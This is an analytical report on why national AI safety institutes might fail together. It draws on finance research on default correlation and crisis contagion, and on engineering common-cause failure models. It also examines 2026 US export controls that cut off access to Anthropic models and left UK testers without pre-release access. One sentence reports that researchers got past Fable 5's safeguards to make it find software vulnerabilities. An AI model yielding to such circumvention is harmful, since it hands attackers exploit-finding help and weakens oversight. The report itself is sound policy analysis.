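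When failure rates differ, the probability of total loss cannot exceed the lowest of them. If four institutions each have a 20% chance of failing and a fifth has a 5% chance, the chance that all five fail is at most 5%, however closely their failures are linked. One very secure institution therefore guarantees a low limit even when the dependence between institutions is unknown, which adding any number of institutions at 20% cannot do.

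Knowing that the correlation is 0.25 narrows the original five institutions' chance of total loss to between 0 and 8%. The chance is 8% if, out of every 100 periods, all five fail in eight, exactly one fails in 60 and none fails in 32. It is 0 if three fail in 20 periods, two fail in another 20 and none fails in the remaining 60. These figures follow from the constraints in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999), which derives the limits for any number of borrowers with the same default rate and correlation. The paper calls the patterns that produce the highest values "highly pathological", because one institution's failure would have to prevent the others from failing, except in the periods when all of them fail.

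They also derived limits for the more natural situation in which institutions fail independently once the state of the world is given. In the five-institution example, these limits put the chance of total loss between 0.5% and 5.9%. The mild and complete cases are the two ends of this range, so no other mixture of good and bad conditions with the same failure rate and correlation can give a lower or higher chance. The range would no longer hold if one institution's failure directly caused another's.

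Even in large groups, the default rate and the correlation leave a wide range of possible risk. For 1,000 loans with a 5% default rate and a correlation of about 0.077, Babbs and Johnson found that three standard industry models put the chance of 500 or more defaults between 0.04% and 0.11%. The default rate and the correlation alone are consistent with any chance from 0 to 1.8%. The models' estimates were fairly close mostly because the models made similar assumptions about the shape of the shocks. Fontana and colleagues found that for 100 borrowers with a default rate of 1.7% and a correlation of one sixth, the number of defaults that a lender could be 99% sure of not exceeding could be anywhere from 2 to 55.

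Doria and colleagues, who wanted to predict losses on a large set of credit cards, judged the exact distribution of shocks less important than the default rate and the correlation. They relied on a textbook conclusion that, once those two are fixed, the distribution seems to matter only for the worst 1% of outcomes. They therefore chose the beta distribution, which is convenient and lets conditions range continuously from good to bad. In the five-institution example, the beta distribution gives a 1.6% chance of total loss, and with ten institutions about 0.4%. Both figures lie between those for the mild and severe cases.

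That is a reasonable middle estimate if nothing better is available. But a card issuer sets aside money against a bad year and can often treat the worst 1% of outcomes as a separate problem. Those outcomes are the ones that matter to someone who wants to know whether any safety capacity would survive. With only five institutions and a 20% failure rate, the shape of the shock distribution also matters for outcomes less extreme than the worst 1%, since total loss happens 5.9% of the time in the complete case. There is also no evidence that political shocks follow a beta distribution.

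### What can stand in for the limit

Tail dependence is a limit, so nobody can observe it directly, but researchers can approximate it with enough data. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026), a study of cryptocurrencies, checks whether the chance of a joint crash levels off or keeps falling as the definition of a crash becomes more extreme. This check is possible for assets with a long series of price changes.

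The tail dependence coefficient does not suit a handful of AI safety institutions. Under the definition used here, an institution either fails or survives, so there is no scale of increasingly extreme failures. A 20% chance of failure is also far from the limit in which q shrinks to zero. Joint failure probabilities have to replace the coefficient. The most direct is the chance of total loss. Another, closer to tail dependence, is the chance that all the others fail given that one has failed. In the five-institution example, this conditional probability is 0.16% under independence, 2.6% in the mild case, 16% in the severe case and 29% in the complete case.

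These probabilities are easier to interpret than a limit, but they are about as hard to estimate. De Vecchi and colleagues note that even lenders rarely have the data they would need, because several borrowers seldom default at the same time. For institutions, suppose that a period is a four-year term of government and that ten periods pass without a total loss. This forty-year record would occur 95% of the time in the mild case and 54% of the time in the complete case. The real institutes have a much shorter record, so a planner cannot yet use it to determine which case is closer to the truth.

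Partial failures would be somewhat more informative. A period in which exactly four of the five institutions failed would be about 19 times as likely in the mild case as in the complete one, where the shock makes all five fail. A planner would still need many periods to estimate the pattern with any precision. It is more practical to estimate the parts of the formula separately: which events could strike institutions in several countries at once, how often they might occur, and what share of the institutions would fail as a result.

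## Do correlations rise in crises? The evidence from finance

Unlike AI safety institutions, stock markets have decades of records, which economists have used to check whether diversification fails when investors most need it. Markets in different countries do fall together more closely than they rise together. Economists disagree about whether crises create new links between markets or expose existing ones, and the right response depends on which is true.

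### Markets fall together more than they rise together

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, compared monthly stock returns (percentage changes in value) in the United States with those in Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. For each pair of countries, they estimated the correlation between returns that were more than a threshold distance from each market's average, and then raised the threshold. Under a normal distribution, which has no tail dependence, this correlation would shrink towards zero at the same rate for falls and rises. The table shows the results for the United States and Britain, whose returns had an overall correlation of 0.52.

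| Distance from the average return | Correlation in falls | Correlation in rises | Expected under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points or more | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points or more | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points or more | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 points or more | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points or more | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

For large gains, the correlation declines roughly as a normal distribution predicts, but for large losses it increases. At the thresholds that Longin and Solnik judged most reliable, the correlation averaged 0.505 for losses and 0.124 for gains across the four country pairs. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except the United States and Japan. The crash of October 1987 doesn't explain the result, since the British market had 19 months with losses of more than 10%. But 19 months in 38 years is a small sample, and the individual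 estimates are imprecise.

The pattern also appears within one country. Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, grouped American companies by industry, size and other traits, and compared each group with the whole American market between 1963 and 1998. When both fell, their correlation averaged about 0.88, against the 0.76 that a normal distribution would imply. When both rose, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from what a normal distribution would imply. The departures were largest for companies whose shares usually responded least to the market, and were also significant in traditionally defensive industries such as utilities. A weak link to the market in ordinary times therefore did not reliably predict a weak link when the market fell.

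Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, extended the comparison to many kinds of asset. Between January 1970 and June 2017, the correlation between American stocks and those of other developed countries was 0.87 in the worst 1% of months for American stocks and -0.17 in the best 1%. One percent of that period is only about six months, so Page and Panariello also included less extreme months, weighting them less the further they were from the extreme. Property, corporate bonds and hedge funds (lightly regulated funds that often promise returns unrelated to the stock market) all followed stocks more closely in bad months than in good ones.

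Some of these assets had looked like good protection until a severe crisis. In data ending in February 2008, mortgage-backed securities (bundles of home loans sold to investors) were among the few assets that seemed to decouple from stocks when markets fell. In the last quarter of that year, they fell with the rest. Page and Panariello also cite a finding that, during the 2008 crisis, a portfolio spread over American, foreign and emerging-market stocks, bonds and property did 9 percentage points worse than a simple mix of American stocks and bonds. Most of the assets in the more diversified portfolio were exposed to the same crash.

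Private equity and directly owned property look independent for a different reason. Their reported quarterly returns are in effect averages over several past quarters, so a sudden fall in their true value shows up late and looks smaller. Page and Panariello report that this smoothing accounts for almost all of these assets' apparent advantage as diversifiers.

Government bonds were the main exception. They tended to gain value when stocks crashed, because frightened investors bought them for safety. Stocks gave weaker protection when bonds fell, because both could fall together, as they did in 2013 when the head of the US central bank first raised the idea of reducing its support for the economy.

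### How volatility alone can raise a correlation

Many economists have compared correlations before and during a crisis and treated a significant rise as evidence of contagion, meaning that the crisis had strengthened the links between markets. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, argued that this comparison is biased because measured correlations rise when prices become more volatile, even if one market responds to the other exactly as before. They used "interdependence" to mean a strong link that exists in both calm periods and crises.

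Suppose market Y moves half as much as market X, in the same direction, and also has random movements of its own. In calm times the variance of X is 1 and the variance of Y's own movements is 0.75. The variance of Y is then 0.5² × 1 + 0.75 = 1, the covariance is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.5.

Now suppose a crisis quadruples the variance of X and changes nothing else. The covariance becomes 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the variance of Y becomes 0.5² × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the correlation is 2/√(4 × 1.75), or about 0.76. A change in X still moves Y by half as much, but the correlation has risen because X's larger swings account for more of Y's movement.

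Forbes and Rigobon reversed this calculation to recover the underlying correlation:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √[1 + δ(1 - measured correlation²)]

Here δ is the proportional increase in the variance of X, which is 3 when the variance quadruples. Putting in 0.76 gives back 0.5.

The bias can be large. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, a later review by Rigobon (2016), noted that variances commonly increase tenfold in such crises. The table applies the formula to three unchanged links.

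| Correlation in calm times | Measured when the variance of X is 4 times as large | Measured when it is 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Forbes and Rigobon then tested for contagion in three crises, with and without the correction. They counted a country as a case of contagion if its market's correlation with the market where the crisis began was significantly higher during the crisis than over the full period.

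| Crisis | Other markets tested | Cases before correction | Cases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market crash, 1987 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Collapse of the Mexican peso, 1994 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Hong Kong crash, 1997 | 27 | 15 | 1 (Italy) |

Argentina had been a standard example of contagion from Mexico. Its measured correlation with the Mexican market during the peso crisis was 0.86, but the corrected figure was 0.50, not far above the 0.40 for the full period. Changing the dates, the currency, or the market treated as the source of the Asian crisis made little difference to the overall result. Forbes and Rigobon's 2002 published version also reports virtually no increase in corrected correlations in the three crises.

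The correction does not remove the difference between falls and rises. Longin and Solnik gave their own example of the bias. If two markets have normally distributed returns with a constant correlation of 0.5, they will show a correlation of 0.21 in the half of months when the American market moved least and 0.62 in the other half. Longin and Solnik therefore compared their estimates with what a normal distribution would produce at the same thresholds. They also simulated a model in which volatility changed over time while the correlation stayed constant, and it did not reproduce the high correlation in extreme falls. Campbell, Koedijk and Kofman, in *Increased Correlation in Bear Markets*, designed a measure to avoid the bias and still found a significant increase in correlation among extreme returns.

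Volatility can therefore explain much of the jump in correlation during a particular crisis, but not why, over several decades, large falls have been more closely linked than large rises.

### Doubts about the correction

The correction also has a weakness, because it depends on where the extra volatility comes from. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005) argued in *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'* that the finding of no contagion rested on arbitrary and unrealistic assumptions about the variance of country-specific shocks.

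How a crisis changes the correlation between two markets depends on the source of the extra variance. Suppose Hong Kong and another market both respond fully to a global factor with a variance of 1, and each also has local movements with a variance of 1. Each market's total variance is 2, and their correlation is 0.5. A crisis raises Hong Kong's variance from 2 to 8. If all the extra variance comes from the global factor, the correlation rises to 7/8, or 0.88. If it all comes from local trouble in Hong Kong, the correlation falls to 1/√(8 × 2) = 0.25, because most of Hong Kong's movement is unrelated to the other market.

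The links are unchanged in both cases. But an economist who measured a correlation of 0.76 during the crisis and applied Forbes and Rigobon's formula would correct it to 0.5 and conclude that there was no contagion. That conclusion would be badly wrong if the trouble began entirely in Hong Kong, because unchanged links would then have produced a correlation of only 0.25.

Corsetti and colleagues applied their argument to the Hong Kong crash of 1997. Existing tests found no evidence of contagion in 16 of 17 countries, but their own analysis found it in at least five. Forbes and Rigobon had acknowledged that unobserved common shocks could bias their correction, but they had used interest rates to control partly for these shocks and expected the remaining effect to be small.

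Crises are also short, which makes any change in the links between markets hard to detect. *Testing for contagion using correlations* (2001), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, warns that the small number of observations in a crisis seriously weakens these tests. Forbes and Rigobon's main crisis period was one month for Hong Kong and less than two weeks for Mexico. Even after correction, the correlation between Hong Kong and France rose from 0.25 before the crash to 0.60 during it, and the correlation between the United States and Britain rose from 0.15 to 0.50 in 1987. Neither increase counted as contagion, because the estimates were too imprecise. Some of the "no contagion" results may therefore reflect real increases that the test was too weak to confirm.

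Other methods have given some support to Forbes and Rigobon. In *On the Measurement of the International Propagation of Shocks*, Rigobon (1999) used a test that allows for unobserved common shocks and found that the links among 36 stock markets stayed fairly stable through the major crises of the 1990s. In *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion*, Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues studied the crisis of 2007 to 2009. They tried to predict the returns of 415 portfolios, each covering one industry in one country, and counted unexplained increases in co-movement as contagion. They found only small effects from the United States and the global financial sector, but substantial contagion within countries, which was worse where economic fundamentals were weak. They interpret this as a "wake-up call", in which a crisis abroad makes investors look harder at weaknesses at home.

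Fung and Tam, of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, found a similar division in the Asia-Pacific region. Its stock markets became much more closely linked to the American market after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, but they found no significant evidence of contagion from the United States. Contagion within the region was stronger, perhaps because investors treated its markets alike.

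Most of the joint movement in these crises probably came from large shocks passing through existing links, with some additional contagion that was often local or regional. The evidence is mixed, though, and Rigobon's 2016 review concludes that no single technique can settle the question. He also points out that the boundary between contagion and interdependence depends on the model, because researchers tend to call a link contagion when their model left it out. The crises in Brazil in 1999, Turkey in 2000 and Argentina in 2002 hardly spread at all, seriously affecting only a few small countries with very close ties.

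### Why the cause matters for the remedy

An investor who has to sell during a crisis loses money under either explanation. In the example of markets X and Y, the variance of a portfolio split equally between them rises from 0.75 to about 2.4 when the variance of X quadruples, even though this is interdependence and the link between the markets has not changed.

The explanation matters much more to someone who wants to prevent the next joint loss. Forbes and Rigobon noted that contagion could justify emergency lending by the International Monetary Fund, because a sound economy might need protection from a panic that has little to do with it. If the losses instead reach the country through ordinary trade links, emergency money may reduce the damage, but the country will still be exposed in the next crisis.

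Each explanation for why markets fall together in a crisis suggests a different way to protect a group of AI safety institutions. If the institutions are permanently linked, a planner can look for the links in ordinary years, for example in funding agreements and contracts, and weaken them before a shock comes. If the links form only during a crisis, an inspection in calm years could miss them, and the planner would need protections that work during the crisis, such as a rule that delays any decision to withdraw funding. If shocks abroad mainly draw attention to weaknesses at home, as in the wake-up call explanation, the best protection may be to strengthen the weakest institutions. These are inferences from research on markets, and nobody has tested them on AI safety institutions.

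### Diversification over longer periods

Asness, Israelov and Liew (2011), in *International Diversification Works (Eventually)*, accepted that spreading money across countries gives little protection in a sudden crash, because markets tend to fall together. But many investors hold stocks for decades, and they found that diversification protects investors much better over long periods, when differences in countries' economic performance matter more than short panics.

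Suppose a panic cuts prices in every market by 30% and they recover within three years, while one country's market grows 3% a year more slowly than the rest. The slower growth hardly matters in the year of the panic. After 20 years, the panic no longer affects prices, but the slow market is worth about 46% less than the others. An investor who put all her money in that market has lost almost half of what she could have had, while one who put in a tenth of hers has lost about 5%.

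More recent evidence also supports spreading investments across countries. Alpha Architect's *Diversification During Hard Times* summarises a study by Attig and Sy (2023) of 70,425 securities from 48 markets between 1995 and 2021. Over the whole period, spreading money across countries reduced risk more than spreading it across industries. The benefits lasted through the Asian financial crisis, the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and were larger in recessions than in expansions. Among developed countries, however, spreading across industries has worked slightly better since 2000, because their markets have become closely integrated.

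Diversification can become more valuable even as correlations rise. Attig and Sy measured how far the returns of countries and industries diverged, and returns can diverge further in a volatile period even if they are more correlated. Suppose two markets each have a variance of 16 and a correlation of 0.5. Splitting money equally between them lowers the variance to 12, a reduction of 4. In a crisis, each market's variance rises to 64 and the correlation to 0.75, and the same split lowers the variance to 56, a reduction of 8. Diversification now removes an eighth of the variance instead of a quarter, but twice as much in absolute terms. The investor is still right to diversify, but the portfolio is much riskier than before the crisis.

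### What carries over to institutions

Mortgage-backed securities show that a quiet record can be misleading in practice as well as in theory. The same caution applies to AI safety institutions, and so does the volatility problem. If four institutions failed in the same year, that would not necessarily mean they had become more closely connected, because an unusually large shock might have reached them through links that had always existed.

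Correlations between stock markets, such as the 0.87 found in their worst months, are not estimates of the correlation between governments.

Longin and Solnik's estimates of extreme correlation were imprecise even with 456 monthly returns for each country. The oldest government AI safety institutes have existed for only about three years. Researchers could enlarge the sample by including older kinds of public body, but they would then have to argue that those bodies respond to politics in the same way as the institutes.

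Financial contagion usually spreads within weeks, according to Rigobon, and researchers need daily or weekly data to follow it. Governments typically set budgets only once a year, so an institute's published budget may show no sign of trouble for months after staff have begun to leave or a company has withdrawn access to its models. Slow reporting makes private equity look safer and more independent than it is, and it could do the same for these institutions.

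Investors can sell shares in many countries within minutes, and a bank that loses money in one country may stop lending in another. Government AI safety institutes have no shared investor who could sell them all in a panic. Governments also hold elections on different dates and usually take months to change a budget, so AI safety institutions may be less prone to sudden panics than markets are. But a funder or AI company that several institutions depend on could still affect all of them quickly.

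The contagion that reached emerging markets in September 2008 had ended by the middle of 2009, and a year later their economies were growing again. An investor who could wait would have recovered much of the loss. An institute that loses its specialists and its access to models may not recover so quickly, and dangerous models could appear in the meantime. The argument that diversification pays off over the long term depends on surviving the crash and benefiting from the rebound, so it is weaker for safety institutes than for investors.

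An investor can offset a bad year in one country with a good year in another because the money is interchangeable, but a very productive year at the UK institute would not restore an enforcement power that the EU had given up.

Part of the long-horizon argument still holds despite these differences. Support for AI safety work might decline in one country over many years, without any crisis elsewhere. Institutions in other countries would protect against that kind of loss even if they offered little protection against a sudden worldwide shock.

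Some research on financial crises concerns governments directly and may be a better guide than stock prices. In his review, Rigobon describes the economist Allan Drazen's theory of "political contagion", which seeks to explain why several European governments abandoned a system of linked exchange rates in the early 1990s. Membership was a burden but brought prestige. Once one country left, leaving became less embarrassing for the next, and belonging to a smaller group was worth less to those who stayed. The international network of AI safety institutes could be vulnerable in the same way if governments value membership mainly for its prestige, but less so if each government would still want its own institute after the others had left.

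## Common causes, transmission and shared dependencies: three ways institutions fail together

Political contagion of the kind Drazen described is only one way in which AI safety institutions in several countries could fail together. There are three main mechanisms:

- In a common cause, one trend strikes every country directly. A worldwide recession might lead ten finance ministries to cut their AI safety institutes, and each would have made the cut even if the other nine countries had not existed.
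- In transmission, a change in one country alters another country's choices through pressure, imitation or competition. If the United States dropped safety testing to speed up its AI companies, another government might do the same so that its own companies could keep up.
- In a shared dependency, institutions in several countries rely on one funder, supplier, method or source of access. When it fails they all lose capacity, even if their own governments still support them.

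A common cause and the failure of a shared dependency are both common shocks. In transmission, a political shock begins in one country and spreads to others.

Governments created the institutes partly by imitating one another. Araujo and colleagues trace the model to a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, and they report that the process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. Singapore then redirected an existing government body to the same kind of work. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought that France might start a second wave of institutes that gave more weight to innovation. Governments may imitate one another in closing institutes too.

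### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers protect important systems with redundancy, which means installing more copies of a part than the system needs. But a single cause can disable several copies, which is called a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami left only one of the emergency diesel generators able to supply power. Another generator in a flooded basement would not have helped. The one that still worked was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and it let the operators keep two of the six reactors cool.

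The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model of such failures in the 1970s. His beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two units fails with probability Q, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βQ + [(1 - β)Q]²

Suppose each of two units fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both units fail together 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each unit's failures are shared, shared failures stop both units 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide another 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent units.

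A third unit would lower the chance that every unit fails only from 0.108% to 0.100%. If failures were independent, it would lower that chance from 0.01% to 0.0001%. The correlation between the units is only about 0.1, which gives little sign that a third unit would add so little protection.

The complete case of the five-institution example has the same structure, with a β of 5.9%/20%, or about 29%.

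Engineers usually keep known shared parts out of β. If two pumps run on one power supply, the power supply gets its own entry in the calculation, with its own failure rate. β then covers the shared causes that engineers haven't identified or can't model separately, such as a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps. When failure records are too sparse to estimate β, engineers can use a checklist such as the one in the international standard IEC 61508, which scores how well the designers have separated and varied the units and converts the score into a value of β. AI safety institutions have no useful failure record, so a planner could likewise list the known dependencies one by one, then make a rough allowance for the unknown ones.

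The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that every shared failure strikes all the units. Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible model in 1967. It gives each possible group of units its own shock, which arrives at random at its own average rate and destroys every unit in that group. Five institutions form 31 such groups, counting each single institution as a group. The beta-factor model includes only six of these shocks, the five that strike one institution and the one that strikes all five.

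The extra detail is useful for the international network of AI safety institutes. A crisis in the European Union might affect the French institute and the European Commission's AI Office but not Singapore's institute. An American ban on foreign access to AI models would affect all ten members except the American one.

Neither model covers transmission, because in both, one unit's failure never makes another's more likely. Engineers treat transmission separately as cascading failure, for example when one power line fails and the extra load brings down the next.

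### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms can produce the same record of failures. Two institutions, A and B, might each fail in 20 periods out of 100 and fail together in eight. A common cause would produce this record if a hostile trend appeared in half of all periods and each government then had an independent 40% chance of closing its institution. Transmission would produce it if B failed 40% of the time when A had failed and 15% of the time otherwise. A shared supplier would produce it if the supplier failed in one period in 17, causing both institutions to fail, and each institution failed 15% of the time for its own reasons when the supplier was working.

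The mechanisms differ in what would happen if somebody intervened. The table shows how often B would fail after each of two changes.

| Mechanism | B's failure rate now | If A could never fail | If B had its own, fully reliable supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Transmission | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Shared dependency | 20% | 20% | 15% |

Nobody can run this experiment on governments, so an observer has to rely on indirect evidence.

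| Evidence | Common cause | Transmission | Shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The same few years, at each country's own pace | One country first, others after a delay | Almost the same moment |
| Who loses capacity | Countries exposed to the trend, even if they have no ties to one another | Countries with close ties to the first, or in competition with it | Everyone who uses the supplier or funder, whatever their politics |
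| Support from the institution's own government | Falls everywhere | Falls after the first country's change | May not change at all |

Political support is probably the most useful of the three, because an institute that loses capacity while its own government is trying to protect it has almost certainly lost something it depended on. Timing can mislead, because a government that expects a powerful ally to change course may move first, so the follower can appear to lead. Economists studying contagion between stock markets had a similar difficulty, because a common shock could look like a new link between markets.

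### Dependence on American developers

Most companies that give institutes early access to their models are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) points out that developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test their models.

The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through agreements with companies. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier voluntary agreements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

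A company could turn away either institute. The British institute also faces the risk that the US government might tell the company to do so. Having several American suppliers does not protect against that risk.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems against attack. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

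Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The directive followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to a Semafor source cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

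Even a careful lawyer might not have foreseen the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely over the cloud was not an export. Companies had relied on three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A foreign institute reviewing its risks in May 2026 could reasonably have concluded that American export law did not apply to its tests.

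On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access to it for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, but Mythos 5's international partners were still waiting for access.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in the same month officials asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Unlike the Anthropic directive, this was a request, not a legal order, but within two weeks one government had restricted the newest models of two competing companies.

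The episode closely fits the description of a shared dependency. Users in every country lost access to the models at the same moment, and the foreign governments involved wanted more access. Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reports that British officials lobbied Washington for an exemption. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that his country had lost the most advanced AI through "a decision taken in another country". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

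The US government objects to this kind of dependence when it is the customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government had insisted in a memo that no AI vendor should be able to cut it off from a vital model, and that the directive made Anthropic cut off allied governments from one.

### Whether evaluators outside the US lost access

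The public record does not show whether foreign evaluators lost access to the two models in June. The directive's wording covered them, since it made no exception for allied governments or safety testing. Chatham House says that the American clampdown on foreign access restricted non-US AI safety institutes, but it names none. According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it had finished at least some of its work by then. It also had access to Mythos 5 at some point, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a report that UK AISI published on 4 August about its tests of that model's hacking abilities. Neither fact shows whether its staff could use the models between 12 and 30 June.

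Some American government testers apparently lost access as well. Defense One (2026) reports, citing a US official, that National Security Agency specialists who test the agency's networks by trying to break in no longer had Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

Even if UK AISI did lose both models for 18 days, it did not fail in the sense used here. It kept its staff, its funding and its access to other models, and 18 days is a small part of a year.

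The evidence for September is much clearer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, in The Next Web, cites the Financial Times' finding that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan quotes a senior official telling Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model".

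The companies had behaved differently. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

In October the White House reversed the request, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety efforts. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind's unreleased models.

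None of this affected UK AISI's budget or staff. But by October Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks, so the institute could no longer test it before release. A short interruption just before a launch can therefore do lasting damage to pre-release testing.

Commentators disagreed about whether the September decision was the start of a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thought it was, and said it was "unserious" for the UK to rely on its institute for more than another two years. The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next major model to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The October reversal slightly favours the more optimistic view. But the US government had by then restricted foreign access twice in four months and backed down both times, which suggests that access is fragile even when it is working.

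### Dependence on a few funders

Independent evaluators and research nonprofits don't need a minister's approval for their budgets, but many of them apply to the same few foundations. The largest for many years has been Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Under the definition of failure used here, a foundation that supplies more than half of a nonprofit's income can make it fail just by withdrawing. If five nonprofits in five countries all depend on the same foundation to that extent, its withdrawal can make all five fail together, just as two pumps on one power supply both stop when the power goes out.

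The FTX Future Fund began making grants in early 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and quickly became a major funder of AI safety research. That November, FTX went bankrupt and the fund's entire staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Grantees could also lose money they had already received, because the bankrupt company's lawyers could try to recover it. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with AI or with the politics of any country where the grantees worked, so a planner who considered only hostile governments would have missed this risk.

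Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost their funding. This showed the value of a second funder, but every group it rescued then depended on Open Philanthropy, the only one of the two funders left.

Government institutes are largely free of this risk because taxpayers fund them. A government institute and a privately funded nonprofit in the same city may therefore be less likely to lose funding at the same time than two nonprofits on different continents with the same donor. The institute and the nonprofit would both still suffer if American developers stopped sharing their models.

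### Two governments, one month

If two governments each halve the budget of their AI safety institute in the same April, the month alone is weak evidence of a link. The UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore all start their financial year in April, so their cuts will tend to cluster there. Suppose each of two governments has an independent 20% chance of making such a cut in a given year, so that both do so in 4% of years. If they were equally likely to act in any month, the two cuts would fall in the same month about once in 300 years. If both always acted in April, this would happen once in 25 years.

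Internal documents would be more informative than the announcements. If both finance ministries had drafted their cuts the previous autumn, before either could have known of the other's plan, imitation would be unlikely, though a third government could still have pressured both privately. Official explanations help less, since a minister who gave in to foreign pressure has reason to say the cuts were meant to save money.

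A common cause becomes more likely if a third government with few ties to the first two faced the same recession or change in public opinion and also made cuts. Transmission becomes more likely if cuts appeared only among one country's close allies.

An observer should also check whether the institutes had lost something they both relied on before the cuts. A developer might have stopped sharing its models with both of them in January, so that by spring each minister saw an institute with little to test. The failure of a shared dependency would then have prompted both budget cuts, even though they would look like two political decisions with a common cause.

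Competition over AI is even harder to classify, because it probably involves both a common cause and transmission. A sudden advance in the technology is a common cause, since it reaches every government at once and may persuade each of them that safety work is optional. But governments also speed up because their rivals have, which is transmission. If the leading country slowed down and the others did too, that would suggest the effect is mostly transmission, whereas a common cause would be more important if they carried on because they want the technology for its own sake.

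A shared dependency can also let one government put pressure on another. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it changed how it regulates online speech. A government that needs access badly enough might give up some of its safety rules to get it. Britain did not visibly do so in October 2026. Butcher reports that when access returned, Britain was preparing tougher rules on AI security and a call for international regulation.

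### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

Adding institutions that are less exposed to a common cause helps protect against it, as does insulating existing ones, for example by fixing their budgets for several years.

Transmission gives planners a reason to protect whichever institution the others follow. In the example of A and B, securing A cut B's failure rate from 20% to 15%, a benefit that an assessment of A alone would not include. Where the cause is competition, governments could promise one another to keep a minimum level of testing so that none had to fear being the only one to slow down, but this promise would not help against a recession.

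The remedies for a shared dependency are a second source or a firmer right to the existing one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. A British law requiring this would stop a developer from refusing on its own initiative, but it would not overrule an American export order. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its model out of Britain.

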